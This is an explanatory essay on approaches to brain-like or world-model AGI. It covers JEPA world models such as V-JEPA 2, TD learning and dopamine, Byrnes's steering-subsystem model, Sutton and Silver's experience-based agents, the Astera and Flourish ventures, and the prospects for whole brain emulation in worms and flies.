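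Suppose a camera films a ball rolling across a lawn. A system can predict the ball's path but not the exact position of each blade of grass. If it predicts pixels, it still has to produce all the grass, which fills most of the image. *OmniRAS* (2026), which applies a JEPA to videos of robot-assisted surgery, gives smoke and glints of light as examples of such unpredictable detail. Ignoring them leaves the network more capacity for the arrangement and movement of instruments and organs.

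A JEPA has two main parts. An encoder *E* turns an image into features, which are simply a list of numbers. A predictor *P* takes these features, and the action if there is one, and predicts the features of the next image. Training reduces the difference between prediction and outcome:

error = ‖*P*(*E*(image now), action) − *E*(next image)‖²

A system that predicts an encoder's output can reach zero error without learning anything. If the encoder produces the same list of numbers for every image, the predictor only has to repeat that list. Researchers call this representation collapse. It cannot happen to a system that predicts pixels, because the pixels do not depend on the encoder.

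*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) prevents collapse by computing the targets with a second encoder. This second encoder's weights are a running average of the first's, so they change slowly, and training never adjusts them directly to make the predictions easier. This works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that researchers have a limited understanding of why, since the procedure does not generally minimise any well-defined quantity.

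Maes and colleagues, who include LeCun, use a more direct method. They add a penalty to the prediction error:

total = prediction error + λ × penalty

The program computes the penalty by projecting the features of many images onto 1,024 random directions and measuring how far the values along each direction depart from a bell curve. If the encoder gave every image the same features, all the values along a direction would be identical, so the penalty would be large. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight and is the only setting the researchers need to tune carefully.

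Neither method guarantees that the features are useful. *OmniRAS* warns that the training error can fall just because the features have changed, even if they represent nothing better, so researchers have to test the features on other tasks. A JEPA that makes a single prediction also has trouble with an uncertain future. If a ball on a ridge could roll left or right, the model may predict a blend of the two that matches neither. *VJEPA* (2026) instead predicts a range of outcomes with probabilities, but according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), only theory and toy experiments support this version so far.

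### V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is the largest published test of LeCun's idea. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their features. Because these videos contain no record of a robot's actions, the team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on just under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including failed attempts. This version, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how the features will change after a given movement.

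The robot receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup in the right place, and plans as follows:

1. The encoder computes the features of the current camera image and of the goal picture.
2. The program samples 800 possible movements at random.
3. The predictor estimates the features that each movement would lead to. The cost of a movement is the difference between those features and the goal's.
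4. The program keeps the movements with the lowest costs, samples 800 more around them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
5. The robot carries out the best movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

If the only feature were the gripper's position, with the gripper at 2 and the goal at 10, movements of 3, 7 and 12 would take it to 5, 9 and 14. Those positions are 5, 1 and 4 away from the goal, so the program would look for better movements near 7. The real features are about 360,000 numbers per image, but the procedure is the same. The robot needs no reward and no practice at the particular task.

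Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded movements. The table gives the average success rates, based on ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
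| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With only 20 trials per task, these figures are rough. An observed success rate of 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 56 to 94 per cent. Still, the advantage over Octo is too large and consistent to be luck, and V-JEPA 2-AC used much less robot data.

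The team also compared the system with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they adapted to predict the results of a robot's actions. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. Picking up and placing an object in 18 movements would therefore take 72 minutes of planning with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2-AC. In the one laboratory where both were tested, Cosmos never succeeded at this task, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with the cup and 50 per cent with the box. Part of the gap in success rates may come from the search, since the researchers let Cosmos consider only 80 movements per round to keep the time manageable. The comparison is strong evidence that predicting features makes planning faster, but weaker evidence that it makes the predictions more accurate.

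People also did some of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave the robot three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The robot planned only one movement ahead, and the program switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of movements. Assran and colleagues explain that longer plans are hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

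Outside robotics, V-JEPA 2 predicted what a person in a cooking video would do one second later much better than earlier systems did, although it got worse further ahead. Assran and colleagues also connected the encoder to a language model, which could then answer questions about videos. This suggests that LeCun's architecture can complement language models, even though he considers them a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.

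### Results in 2026 and AMI Labs

Much of the work in 2026 has made JEPAs smaller and faster. LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues built with the bell-curve penalty, has only 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a rival that uses a large pretrained encoder. In simulation, it beat that rival at pushing a block into position and at steering a two-jointed arm, but was slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions. On the easiest task, moving between two rooms, it did worse than both of the JEPAs it was compared with. Maes and colleagues suggest that the penalty caused this, because it pushes the features to spread over 192 dimensions when the scene can vary in only a few.

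Another test of LeWorldModel came from developmental psychology, where researchers have found that infants look longer at impossible events. The model's prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but not significantly when an object changed colour. This suggests that it had learned something about how objects move, though calling this "physical understanding" would be generous.

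Short plans remain the main limitation, and several groups are working on it. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses the LeWorldModel method but treats a whole skill as one action, so long tasks need fewer predictions. In *LeWAM* (2026), a single network both proposes actions and predicts their results, which narrows the search. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) adapts the architecture to driving. These are sensible improvements, but each system is specialized, and nobody has yet shown a JEPA that learns one kind of task and then handles a very different one. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that even preprints from LeCun's own circle showed current models were still brittle.

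LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which is based in Paris. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, the company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, almost twice what the founders had planned, at a valuation of $3.5 billion. The investors included Jeff Bezos's investment firm, Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures. At the time the company had no product or research results of its own. Its chief executive is Alexandre Lebrun, who co-founded the medical software company Nabla.

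AMI says it wants to build systems that understand the real world, remember, reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde* reports that it would begin with research and only gradually work with commercial partners. LeCun hopes to eventually build a "universal world model", but The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* notes that he gave no date for even the first model. In September 2026, TechCrunch reported that AMI and similar companies were keeping much of their work secret, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The size of the funding round shows how confident investors are in LeCun, but the published evidence for his approach still comes mostly from Meta and universities.

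### What counts as a world model?

People now use "world model" to mean very different things. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs builds world models, calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). LeCun complains in the same article that the term is becoming a buzzword. He uses it to mean something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions.

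World Labs' Marble turns a description into a three-dimensional scene, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a landscape that a user can explore for a few minutes. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese digest of an English article, argues that Marble is a 3D video generator and Genie 3 a video game simulator. Neither is a true world model by its definition, because a true world model is part of an agent and helps it decide what to do. By that standard, an agent that can generate a video of a falling glass must also be able to predict what would happen if it moved the glass away from the edge, and use that prediction to decide what to do.

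The distinction between generators and world models is not always clear, however. An agent can train inside Genie 3's landscapes, and Assran and colleagues used a video generator to control a robot, though it did so badly. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to predict Minecraft from recordings of human players, practised inside its own predictions, and could then mine diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions. It learns to reconstruct pixels, which LeCun considers the wrong approach, but Danijar Hafner, who led the project, says it makes its predictions in an abstract space. Hafner also questions whether a system should compress its picture of the world as severely as a JEPA does. A detail that seems irrelevant while a robot stacks boxes, such as a wet patch on the floor, may matter when the robot starts to walk.

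Randall Balestriero, who worked on LeWorldModel, accepts that the biggest unknown is how to tell whether a system has kept the useful features. Researchers can measure success on a single task, but for a general system they would need to know which details will matter in tasks nobody has thought of yet.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks. She finds it unclear what a world model should model, and whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce the flexible intelligence people hope for. She expects world models to bring real improvements, but notes that current systems are also poor at judging what they know and how uncertain their predictions are. Better predictions would not necessarily fix this. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that people have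 a single world model. He thinks they switch between many models depending on the task, including models of other people's minds, and that making one model bigger is unlikely to reproduce this.

Learning to predict can give a system much of the knowledge it needs to act in unfamiliar situations, but even a perfect predictor would have to get its goals from somewhere else. V-JEPA 2-AC can work out which movement will bring a cup closer to its position in a goal image, but a person has to supply the image, and AXIOM pursues rewards that each game's designers chose. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* accordingly treats world models and reinforcement learning as two separate bets within LeCun's plan.

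## What would an AGI driven by reward, as the brain is, consist of?

Evolution gave animals inborn rewards, such as the taste of sugar, and they learn what leads to those rewards. An AGI built the same way would need a source of reward, a way to predict reward, and a way to use those predictions to choose its actions. Of the three, neuroscientists understand prediction best, because the activity of some brain cells closely matches a learning rule that computer scientists had already invented.

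### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Rewards often come long after the events that lead to them. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who began with psychologists' experiments on animal conditioning, developed a method in the 1980s for coping with this delay. Temporal-difference (TD) learning gives each situation a value, *V*, which estimates the reward still to come. Whenever the situation changes, the learner computes an error:

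δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V*(now) is the value of the situation the learner is leaving, and *V*(next) is the value of the one it is entering. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds αδ to *V*(now), where α is the learning rate. A positive error means that things went better than expected, so the update raises the value of the earlier situation.

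Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1. Nothing follows the juice, so *V*(next) is zero when the juice arrives. On the first trial, the light has no value yet, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. On the third, the error is 0.25, and the value rises to 0.875.

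The light also causes an error when it comes on, because the learner moves from a situation worth almost nothing to one with some value. The wait before the light stays worth almost nothing because it gives no clue to when the light will appear.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice arrives | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
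| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The error therefore moves from the juice to the light. If no juice arrives on the fourth trial, the error at that moment is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

Wolfram Schultz had recorded the same pattern in the brains of monkeys. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the recordings with TD learning in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). Midbrain cells that release dopamine fired a burst when a monkey received unexpected juice. After training, they fired at the signal that preceded the juice and no longer at the juice itself. If the juice did not come, they briefly stopped firing when it was due.

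Steinberg and colleagues (2013) found good evidence that dopamine causes learning, which matching activity alone does not prove. Rats that already know that one cue predicts sugar usually learn little about a second cue presented with it, because the sugar doesn't surprise them. When the researchers artificially made dopamine cells fire as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue.

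The match is only approximate. Some dopamine cells respond to movement or novelty, and Jeong and colleagues (2022) argued that dopamine in mice fits TD learning less well than a rule that works backwards from a reward to its likely causes. Even so, brain recordings support TD learning more strongly than they support Hierarchical Temporal Memory or the Thousand Brains theory.

By itself, TD learning would make a slow and rigid AGI. If ten situations lead in sequence to a reward, only the last gains any value on the first trial. The first gains nothing until the tenth trial, when its value becomes about 0.001 with the settings above. Engineers can speed this up, but storing a single value for each situation causes another problem, which Robinson and Berridge (2013) demonstrated with rats. The rats learned that a squirt of unpleasantly salty water followed the appearance of a certain lever,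 and they shrank from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it, although they had not tasted the salt since the change. A simple TD learner would have avoided the lever because its stored value would still have been low.

### Byrnes's model of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has tried to explain how the brain combines reward with planning. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, since revised), a series of posts, he argues that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning, which means that it learns using a world model, and that nobody has yet invented this form for machines. He presents the details as his own view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

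He divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, acquires its knowledge during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reflexes and rewards that evolved. For example, it makes pain bad, and it makes eating good when the body needs food.

The steering subsystem cannot directly interpret activity in the cortex. Evolution could connect it to the taste buds but not to the concept of a bakery, because each person's cortex learns that concept and stores it in its own way. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors, solve this problem. One might learn which patterns of activity in the cortex tend to come before a sweet taste, and another which tend to come before pain. The steering subsystem can then respond to these predictions without needing a concept of a bakery.

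Suppose someone who is hungry looks out at the rain and thinks about going to a bakery. In Byrnes's model, the decision would go roughly as follows, with numbers made up for illustration:

1. The cortex generates the thought of walking to the bakery. Its world model fills in the likely results, a cold walk and a sweet bun.
2. The thought assessors turn this into predictions. One gives 0.8 for sweet food and another gives 0.5 for cold, wet skin.
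3. The steering subsystem combines the predictions with signals from the body. In a hungry person, the food counts in full, so the plan scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. After a large lunch, the food might count for only a quarter as much, and the score would be 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The same predictions can also trigger reflexes, such as salivation.
4. If the score is positive, the thought persists and the person gets up. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and tries another, such as taking an umbrella.
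5. At the bakery, the tongue and skin send real signals. The steering subsystem passes these to the assessors as the correct answers, and they adjust their connections. If the bakery turns out to be closed, the food assessor will predict less food from similar plans.

On the way to the bakery there is no taste yet to learn from, so each assessor uses its latest prediction as the target for its earlier ones, much as TD learning uses *V*(next).

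Engineers would call this an actor-critic system, in which one part proposes actions and another estimates how good they are. Byrnes's announcement *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* adds that the critic's estimate consists of several numbers instead of one. This explains the rats' sudden interest in the salty lever. They had learned that the lever meant salt, and their steering subsystem determined whether salt was good at that moment, so they had nothing to unlearn.

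Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar idea from 2016, that evolution built many specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. A cost function measures the error a learner tries to reduce, so it plays much the same role as a reward. The article calls Byrnes's synthesis of the neuroscience literature "remarkable".

In his post *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues, more controversially, that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem. One of his reasons is that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games without being told the rules, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero, and would never develop a wish to help anyone. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that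 control parenting and social behaviour, and others that control aggression. Byrnes also appeals to the philosopher David Hume's principle that no collection of facts implies what anyone ought to do, so a cortex that only learned to predict would have beliefs but no preferences.

The MuZero example shows that a reinforcement learner needs a reward, but it applies to people only if they are learners of this kind. A language model can behave helpfully after learning to predict text written by helpful people, without an inborn drive to help. Byrnes replies that this sort of imitation, in which predicting an action amounts to performing it, is unlike anything in biology. On his account, people copy each other because they want to. That distinction is plausible, but the rodent cells are better evidence. Even so, nobody has traced the steps from a mouse that looks after its pups to a person who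 campaigns for prison reform.

The model has not been tested in the way that Monty and V-JEPA 2 have. Engineers have built actor-critic systems with world models, but Byrnes does not specify the cortex's learning algorithm in enough detail to program it. No one knows how the brain computes its social rewards either, which matters because Byrnes thinks that an AGI with the wrong reward function would be dangerous. He still expects that finding the cortex's algorithm will be much easier than fully understanding the brain.

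### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Byrnes's model depends on his proposal, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, that more than 90 per cent of the brain learns from scratch, including the whole cortex. He means that these regions, like a neural network with random weights, produce nothing useful until they have learned.

This is a stronger claim than saying that the brain is plastic, or able to change. Byrnes compares plasticity to variables in a computer program. A video game updates its record of what a player is carrying, but that does not make the game a learning algorithm. His claim is also compatible with a good deal of inborn structure. The steering subsystem contains much of it, and genes can lay out the cortex's main connections much as an engineer chooses a network's layout before training.

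Randall O'Reilly, a connectionist who explains thought by networks that learn, agrees with Byrnes that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes thinks that Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George would mostly agree too. He counts among his opponents evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that evolution built specialised mental modules. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as probabilistic programs also disagree with him, because they think that infants start with simple models of objects and other people. Byrnes admits that this summary of the two camps is a caricature. Engineers need a learning algorithm and a suitable set of rewards if O'Reilly is right, but if Tenenbaum is right, they also have to work out what infants know at the start and build it in.

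Newborn babies turn their heads to follow a pattern that looks like a face. O'Reilly cites 1991 work by John Morton and Mark Johnson that attributes this reflex to structures below the cortex, which keep faces in view while the cortex gradually learns to recognise them. If so, a baby can have an inborn interest in faces without any inborn knowledge in its cortex, and the reflex is weaker evidence for an inborn module than it seems.

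Later experiments on faces gave mixed results. Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys that never saw a face, because their keepers wore welding masks. The monkeys did not develop the patches of visual cortex that normally respond to faces, but they did develop ones that responded to hands. This suggests the patches depend on experience. However, Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) asked people blind from birth to feel 3D-printed faces, and found activity in roughly the same region that responds to faces in sighted people. Seeing faces apparently does not determine where the region forms. Both results make sense if genes fix the main connections between regions and experience supplies most of the content.

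The size of the human genome also limits how much content could be inborn. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. The cortex has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so genes cannot set them one by one. This rules out detailed pretraining like that which sets a language model's weights, but not compact rules that produce useful circuits. Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that animals rely heavily on such rules, since many can walk, hide or hunt soon after birth. Byrnes could reply that the brainstem controls much of this behaviour.

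A better argument for Tenenbaum's side is how quickly infants learn. By about four months, babies look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another. By then they have been awake for little more than a thousand hours, whereas V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours of video. Either the cortex starts with some knowledge of objects or it has a much better learning algorithm than any current network, perhaps helped by inborn reflexes that direct attention to informative things. A network that learned as much as a four-month-old from similar data, without built-in knowledge of objects, would be good evidence for Byrnes. LeWorldModel, which reacted to objects that jumped from place to place, is a small step in that direction, but its simulated scenes were far simpler than what an infant sees. For now, the evidence favours Byrnes on detailed knowledge, but he may underestimate how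 much the cortex's inborn wiring helps it learn.

### Sutton and Silver's alternative

Sutton thinks that AI can borrow the idea of reward from animals without copying most of their anatomy. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, argue that language models have learned most of what they can from high-quality human data, and that imitation alone cannot take them far beyond what people already know. They propose an agent that would learn mainly from its own experience, over months or years instead of in separate short conversations. It would plan with a world model and get its rewards from its surroundings instead of from people who judge its answers before seeing the results.

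Their example is an agent that helps someone get fitter. The user states the goal in ordinary language, and a neural network turns it into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. If the user is unhappy with the results, their feedback changes how the network combines these measurements. The agent would therefore learn from both the sensor signals and the user's satisfaction, which is reported less often but corrects those signals.

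Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated another 100 million by practising with software that checks each step. This is an impressive demonstration that experience can greatly extend what a system learns from people, but it also shows how useful the human proofs were as a starting point. Mathematics also suits the method unusually well, because software can check a proof quickly and exactly. Someone's fitness changes over months and for many reasons, so the agent would have trouble telling which piece of advice had helped.

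Silver, Sutton and two colleagues had made a broader claim in *Reward Is Enough* (2021), that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce every ability associated with intelligence. A squirrel that tries to avoid hunger, for example, needs to see, remember where it buried its nuts, and deal with other squirrels. But this shows only that reward would favour these abilities, not that a learner could acquire them in a reasonable time. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the squirrel's brain, including whatever helps it learn so quickly.

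Byrnes would agree with much of the plan, since his model also has an actor, a critic, a world model and continual learning. He differs from Sutton and Silver over what neuroscience can contribute. Byrnes wants to find out how the human steering subsystem produces compassion and other social motives, so that engineers might copy them. Sutton and Silver want a flexible reward that users can adjust, and Sutton's bitter lesson is an argument against elaborate copies of biology. TD learning supports both sides to some extent, since it began as a model of animal learning but became useful only after Sutton and Barto reduced it to a short formula that works on any problem with a reward.

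### Astera

Two organisations are now spending large sums on the opposite bet, that studying the brain more closely will reveal algorithms AI researchers would otherwise miss. One is the Astera Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, which has pursued AGI since 2020 and helped pay for the later revisions of Byrnes's series. Astera (2025) announced a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for her work on the face patches of the monkey brain, with more than $600 million over ten years. *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026) then announced that George would lead AGI research and promised over $1 billion over the coming decade. Neither announcement makes clear whether the $1 billion includes the $600 million.

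Tsao's group intends to record large numbers of brain cells while animals see and do many different things. It hypothesizes that the brain's internal model is compositional, meaning that it builds complex representations from reusable elements, much as a language builds sentences from words. To test this, the researchers plan to write patterns of activity into the brain. Suppose they had identified one pattern for a particular object and another for a position on the left. If the hypothesis is right, combining the two should make an animal perceive that object on the left, even if the researchers had never recorded that combination. This would be a much better test than showing that a theory fits existing recordings, because the researchers would have to predict the effect of a pattern that the brain had not produced itself.

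On the AI side, Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who came with George from Google DeepMind, leads work on world models with hierarchical latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that the system infers but cannot observe. In a hierarchy, a high-level variable might represent making tea, and lower ones filling the kettle and finding a cup, so the system could plan to make tea without considering every hand movement. Astera's *Neuro-AI* also raises the question of how an agent in an unpredictable environment with few rewards can work out which actions earned them. This is a more realistic version of the problem in the ten-step example of TD learning.

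The group will measure its progress on tasks where people do much better than the best AI. This is a demanding standard, but the tasks will have to change often as AI improves. ARC-AGI-1, for example, would once have qualified but no longer does. Astera also plans to publish its neuroscience only outside traditional journals, so that it can share results faster and more openly. That could help other researchers build on the work, but it removes the usual outside check. George faced the same problem with Vicarious's first announcement about CAPTCHAs.

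McCaleb argues that concentrating money on large transformers leaves promising alternatives unexplored. He is probably right that they get too little attention for their potential, but neglect is not evidence that an idea is good. His announcement presented staff and research questions but no working system. By September 2026, Astera's *Neuro* described a growing list of ambitions, including an atlas of the brain's regions and equipment that can read and control single cells, eventually in people. It put understanding and engineering consciousness first, and Astera promised to share results as they came.

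### Flourish

Flourish is a company with a more commercial aim. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who had worked on Microsoft's Internet Explorer and Meta's gesture-reading wristband, founded it in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that it raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, and that Bezos contributed about a fifth of the money. The valuation is weak evidence about the science. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) noted that Reardon is a venture partner at Lux Capital, one of the main investors, and bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026) reported that a short Zoom presentation was enough to secure Bezos's first $50 million.

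Flourish wants to build a system called Cortex AI that learns continuously and runs on 50 watts or less. The company claims that a graphics card in a data centre uses about 30 times as much energy as the human brain to process information. If the brain uses roughly 20 watts, the card uses about 600, or 12 times Cortex AI's limit. But this comparison doesn't measure how much useful work each does, and one card can serve many users. Part of the brain's efficiency may also come from the physical properties of its cells, and a better algorithm on an ordinary chip wouldn't reproduce that part. Flourish is reportedly discussing a special processor with a chipmaker.

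bb.lv reported that Flourish had no results to show in June 2026, though it hoped to present several models soon. The company expects a breakthrough within five years, and in the nearer future it wants to put a continually learning model on consumer devices. That first model can hardly depend on discoveries the company has yet to make. Continual learning would not be new in itself either, since Hierarchical Temporal Memory and Monty could already do it on small problems. The harder task is to add it to a system with something like a language model's range of abilities.

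For the longer-term work, Flourish is setting up a neuroscience laboratory, where cortical columns will be a main subject. It plans to buy electron microscopes, which can show the individual connections between cells in preserved tissue. A detailed wiring diagram could rule out theories that need connections the cortex does not have. But images of dead tissue cannot show how connections changed while the animal was learning, so the laboratory would also need recordings from living brains to find a learning rule.

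## Could a brain be copied without being understood?

Flourish wants detailed maps of brain tissue to work out how the brain learns. Whole brain emulation would instead use such maps to copy a particular brain. Engineers would scan it and build a program that behaves as it would have, even if nobody could explain how the brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), written after a workshop in Oxford, is the standard plan for this.

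Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outward results, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

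### Scan, interpret, simulate

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan has three steps:

1. Scan the brain. Technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are 50 nanometres wide or less, so the workshop's participants thought the images would need to show details of about 5 nanometres.
2. Interpret the images. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. This produces a wiring diagram, or connectome. The software also has to estimate working parameters, such as the strength of each synapse and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell.
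3. Simulate the result. A computer stores the state of every part and repeatedly applies rules for how each part affects its neighbours. A virtual body and environment provide sensations and respond to movements.

One of the simplest rules for a neuron is called "leaky integrate-and-fire". The neuron adds up incoming signals as a voltage, which gradually leaks away, and it fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, each signal adds 4, and half the voltage leaks away every 10 milliseconds. Three signals at almost the same moment bring the voltage to 12, so the neuron fires. If the signals arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the voltage reaches only 4, then 6, then 7, and the neuron does not fire.

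None of these steps requires a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers need only a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules that govern them. If synchronised waves of activity help the brain combine ideas, for example, an accurate simulation of the neurons will produce the waves even if no one knows what they do. But Sandberg and Bostrom concede that engineers need some understanding of brain function to decide which details to record.

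### The cost of detail

The computing power needed depends enormously on which details matter. The table gives some of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for running a human brain in real time.

| Level of detail | What the program tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | Average activity of 100 million groups | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | When each of 100 billion neurons fires, and the state of its synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
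| Electrical compartments | Voltages and currents in 10¹⁵ small pieces of neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Chemistry | About 100 substances in each of 10¹⁶ pieces | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| Single molecules | The position and speed of 10²⁵ molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

For electrical compartments, they assume 1,000 operations per compartment at each time step and 10,000 steps per second, so the total is 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations per second. These figures are rough, and the inputs they list for spiking neurons multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the total they give.

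An emulation can ignore small details only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A program can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits, because slight variations in the electric current do not change them. Turbulent water has no such level, since small eddies can alter large ones. If the brain is like turbulent water in this way, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the right level of detail was somewhere between spiking neurons and chemistry. The computing power needed varies ten-million-fold across that range.

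At the simpler levels, memory and data transfer are now bigger obstacles than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which one leading graphics chip can perform. The simulation also needs one or two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds, and moving data between chips is slow.

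### Why the worm's wiring was not enough

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986, John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical connections. The project took 15 years, and the diagram combined parts of several worms. Computing power is no obstacle for a network this small, yet four decades later no one has faithfully emulated the worm.

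OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, produced a virtual worm that can crawl. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel from the simulated neurons to the body but not back, and the worm cannot learn or find its way by smell or temperature. BAAIWorm (2024) includes feedback from the environment, and it reproduces the real worm's zigzag movement and some basic sensory responses.

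The missing measurements are mostly about what the neurons do:

- *How each neuron responds to input.* Many of the worm's neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of firing. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of its ion channels, the pores that carry current into and out of cells, so OpenWorm borrowed values from other animals.
- *The effect of each synapse.* The diagram shows where two neurons meet, but not how strongly one affects the other or whether it excites or inhibits it.
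- *Signals that bypass the wiring.* The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can influence distant cells. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to stimulate individual neurons while recording others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict.
- *Activity across the whole animal.* No large dataset covers even 90 per cent of the neurons at once. One of the best recorded about 150 neurons in the head, fewer than two times per second, in sessions of 16 minutes.

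Many different sets of values for the model's unknowns can fit the same recordings, so researchers cannot identify the right values by fitting the model to recordings alone. They need experiments that disturb individual neurons and measure the effects, as Randi and colleagues did.

The worm is strong evidence that wiring alone is insufficient, but weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, because the necessary tools are recent and few people work in the field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. If a well-funded project measured all these properties in the worm and its emulation still failed, that would be much stronger evidence against the idea.

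### A fly in a virtual body

Researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, inferring from each neuron's chemical signals whether it excites or inhibits others. The model correctly predicted parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming, so researchers can learn a good deal about some behaviours from wiring. But feeding and grooming are fairly fixed responses to taste or touch, and are probably easier to predict than behaviour that depends on memory.

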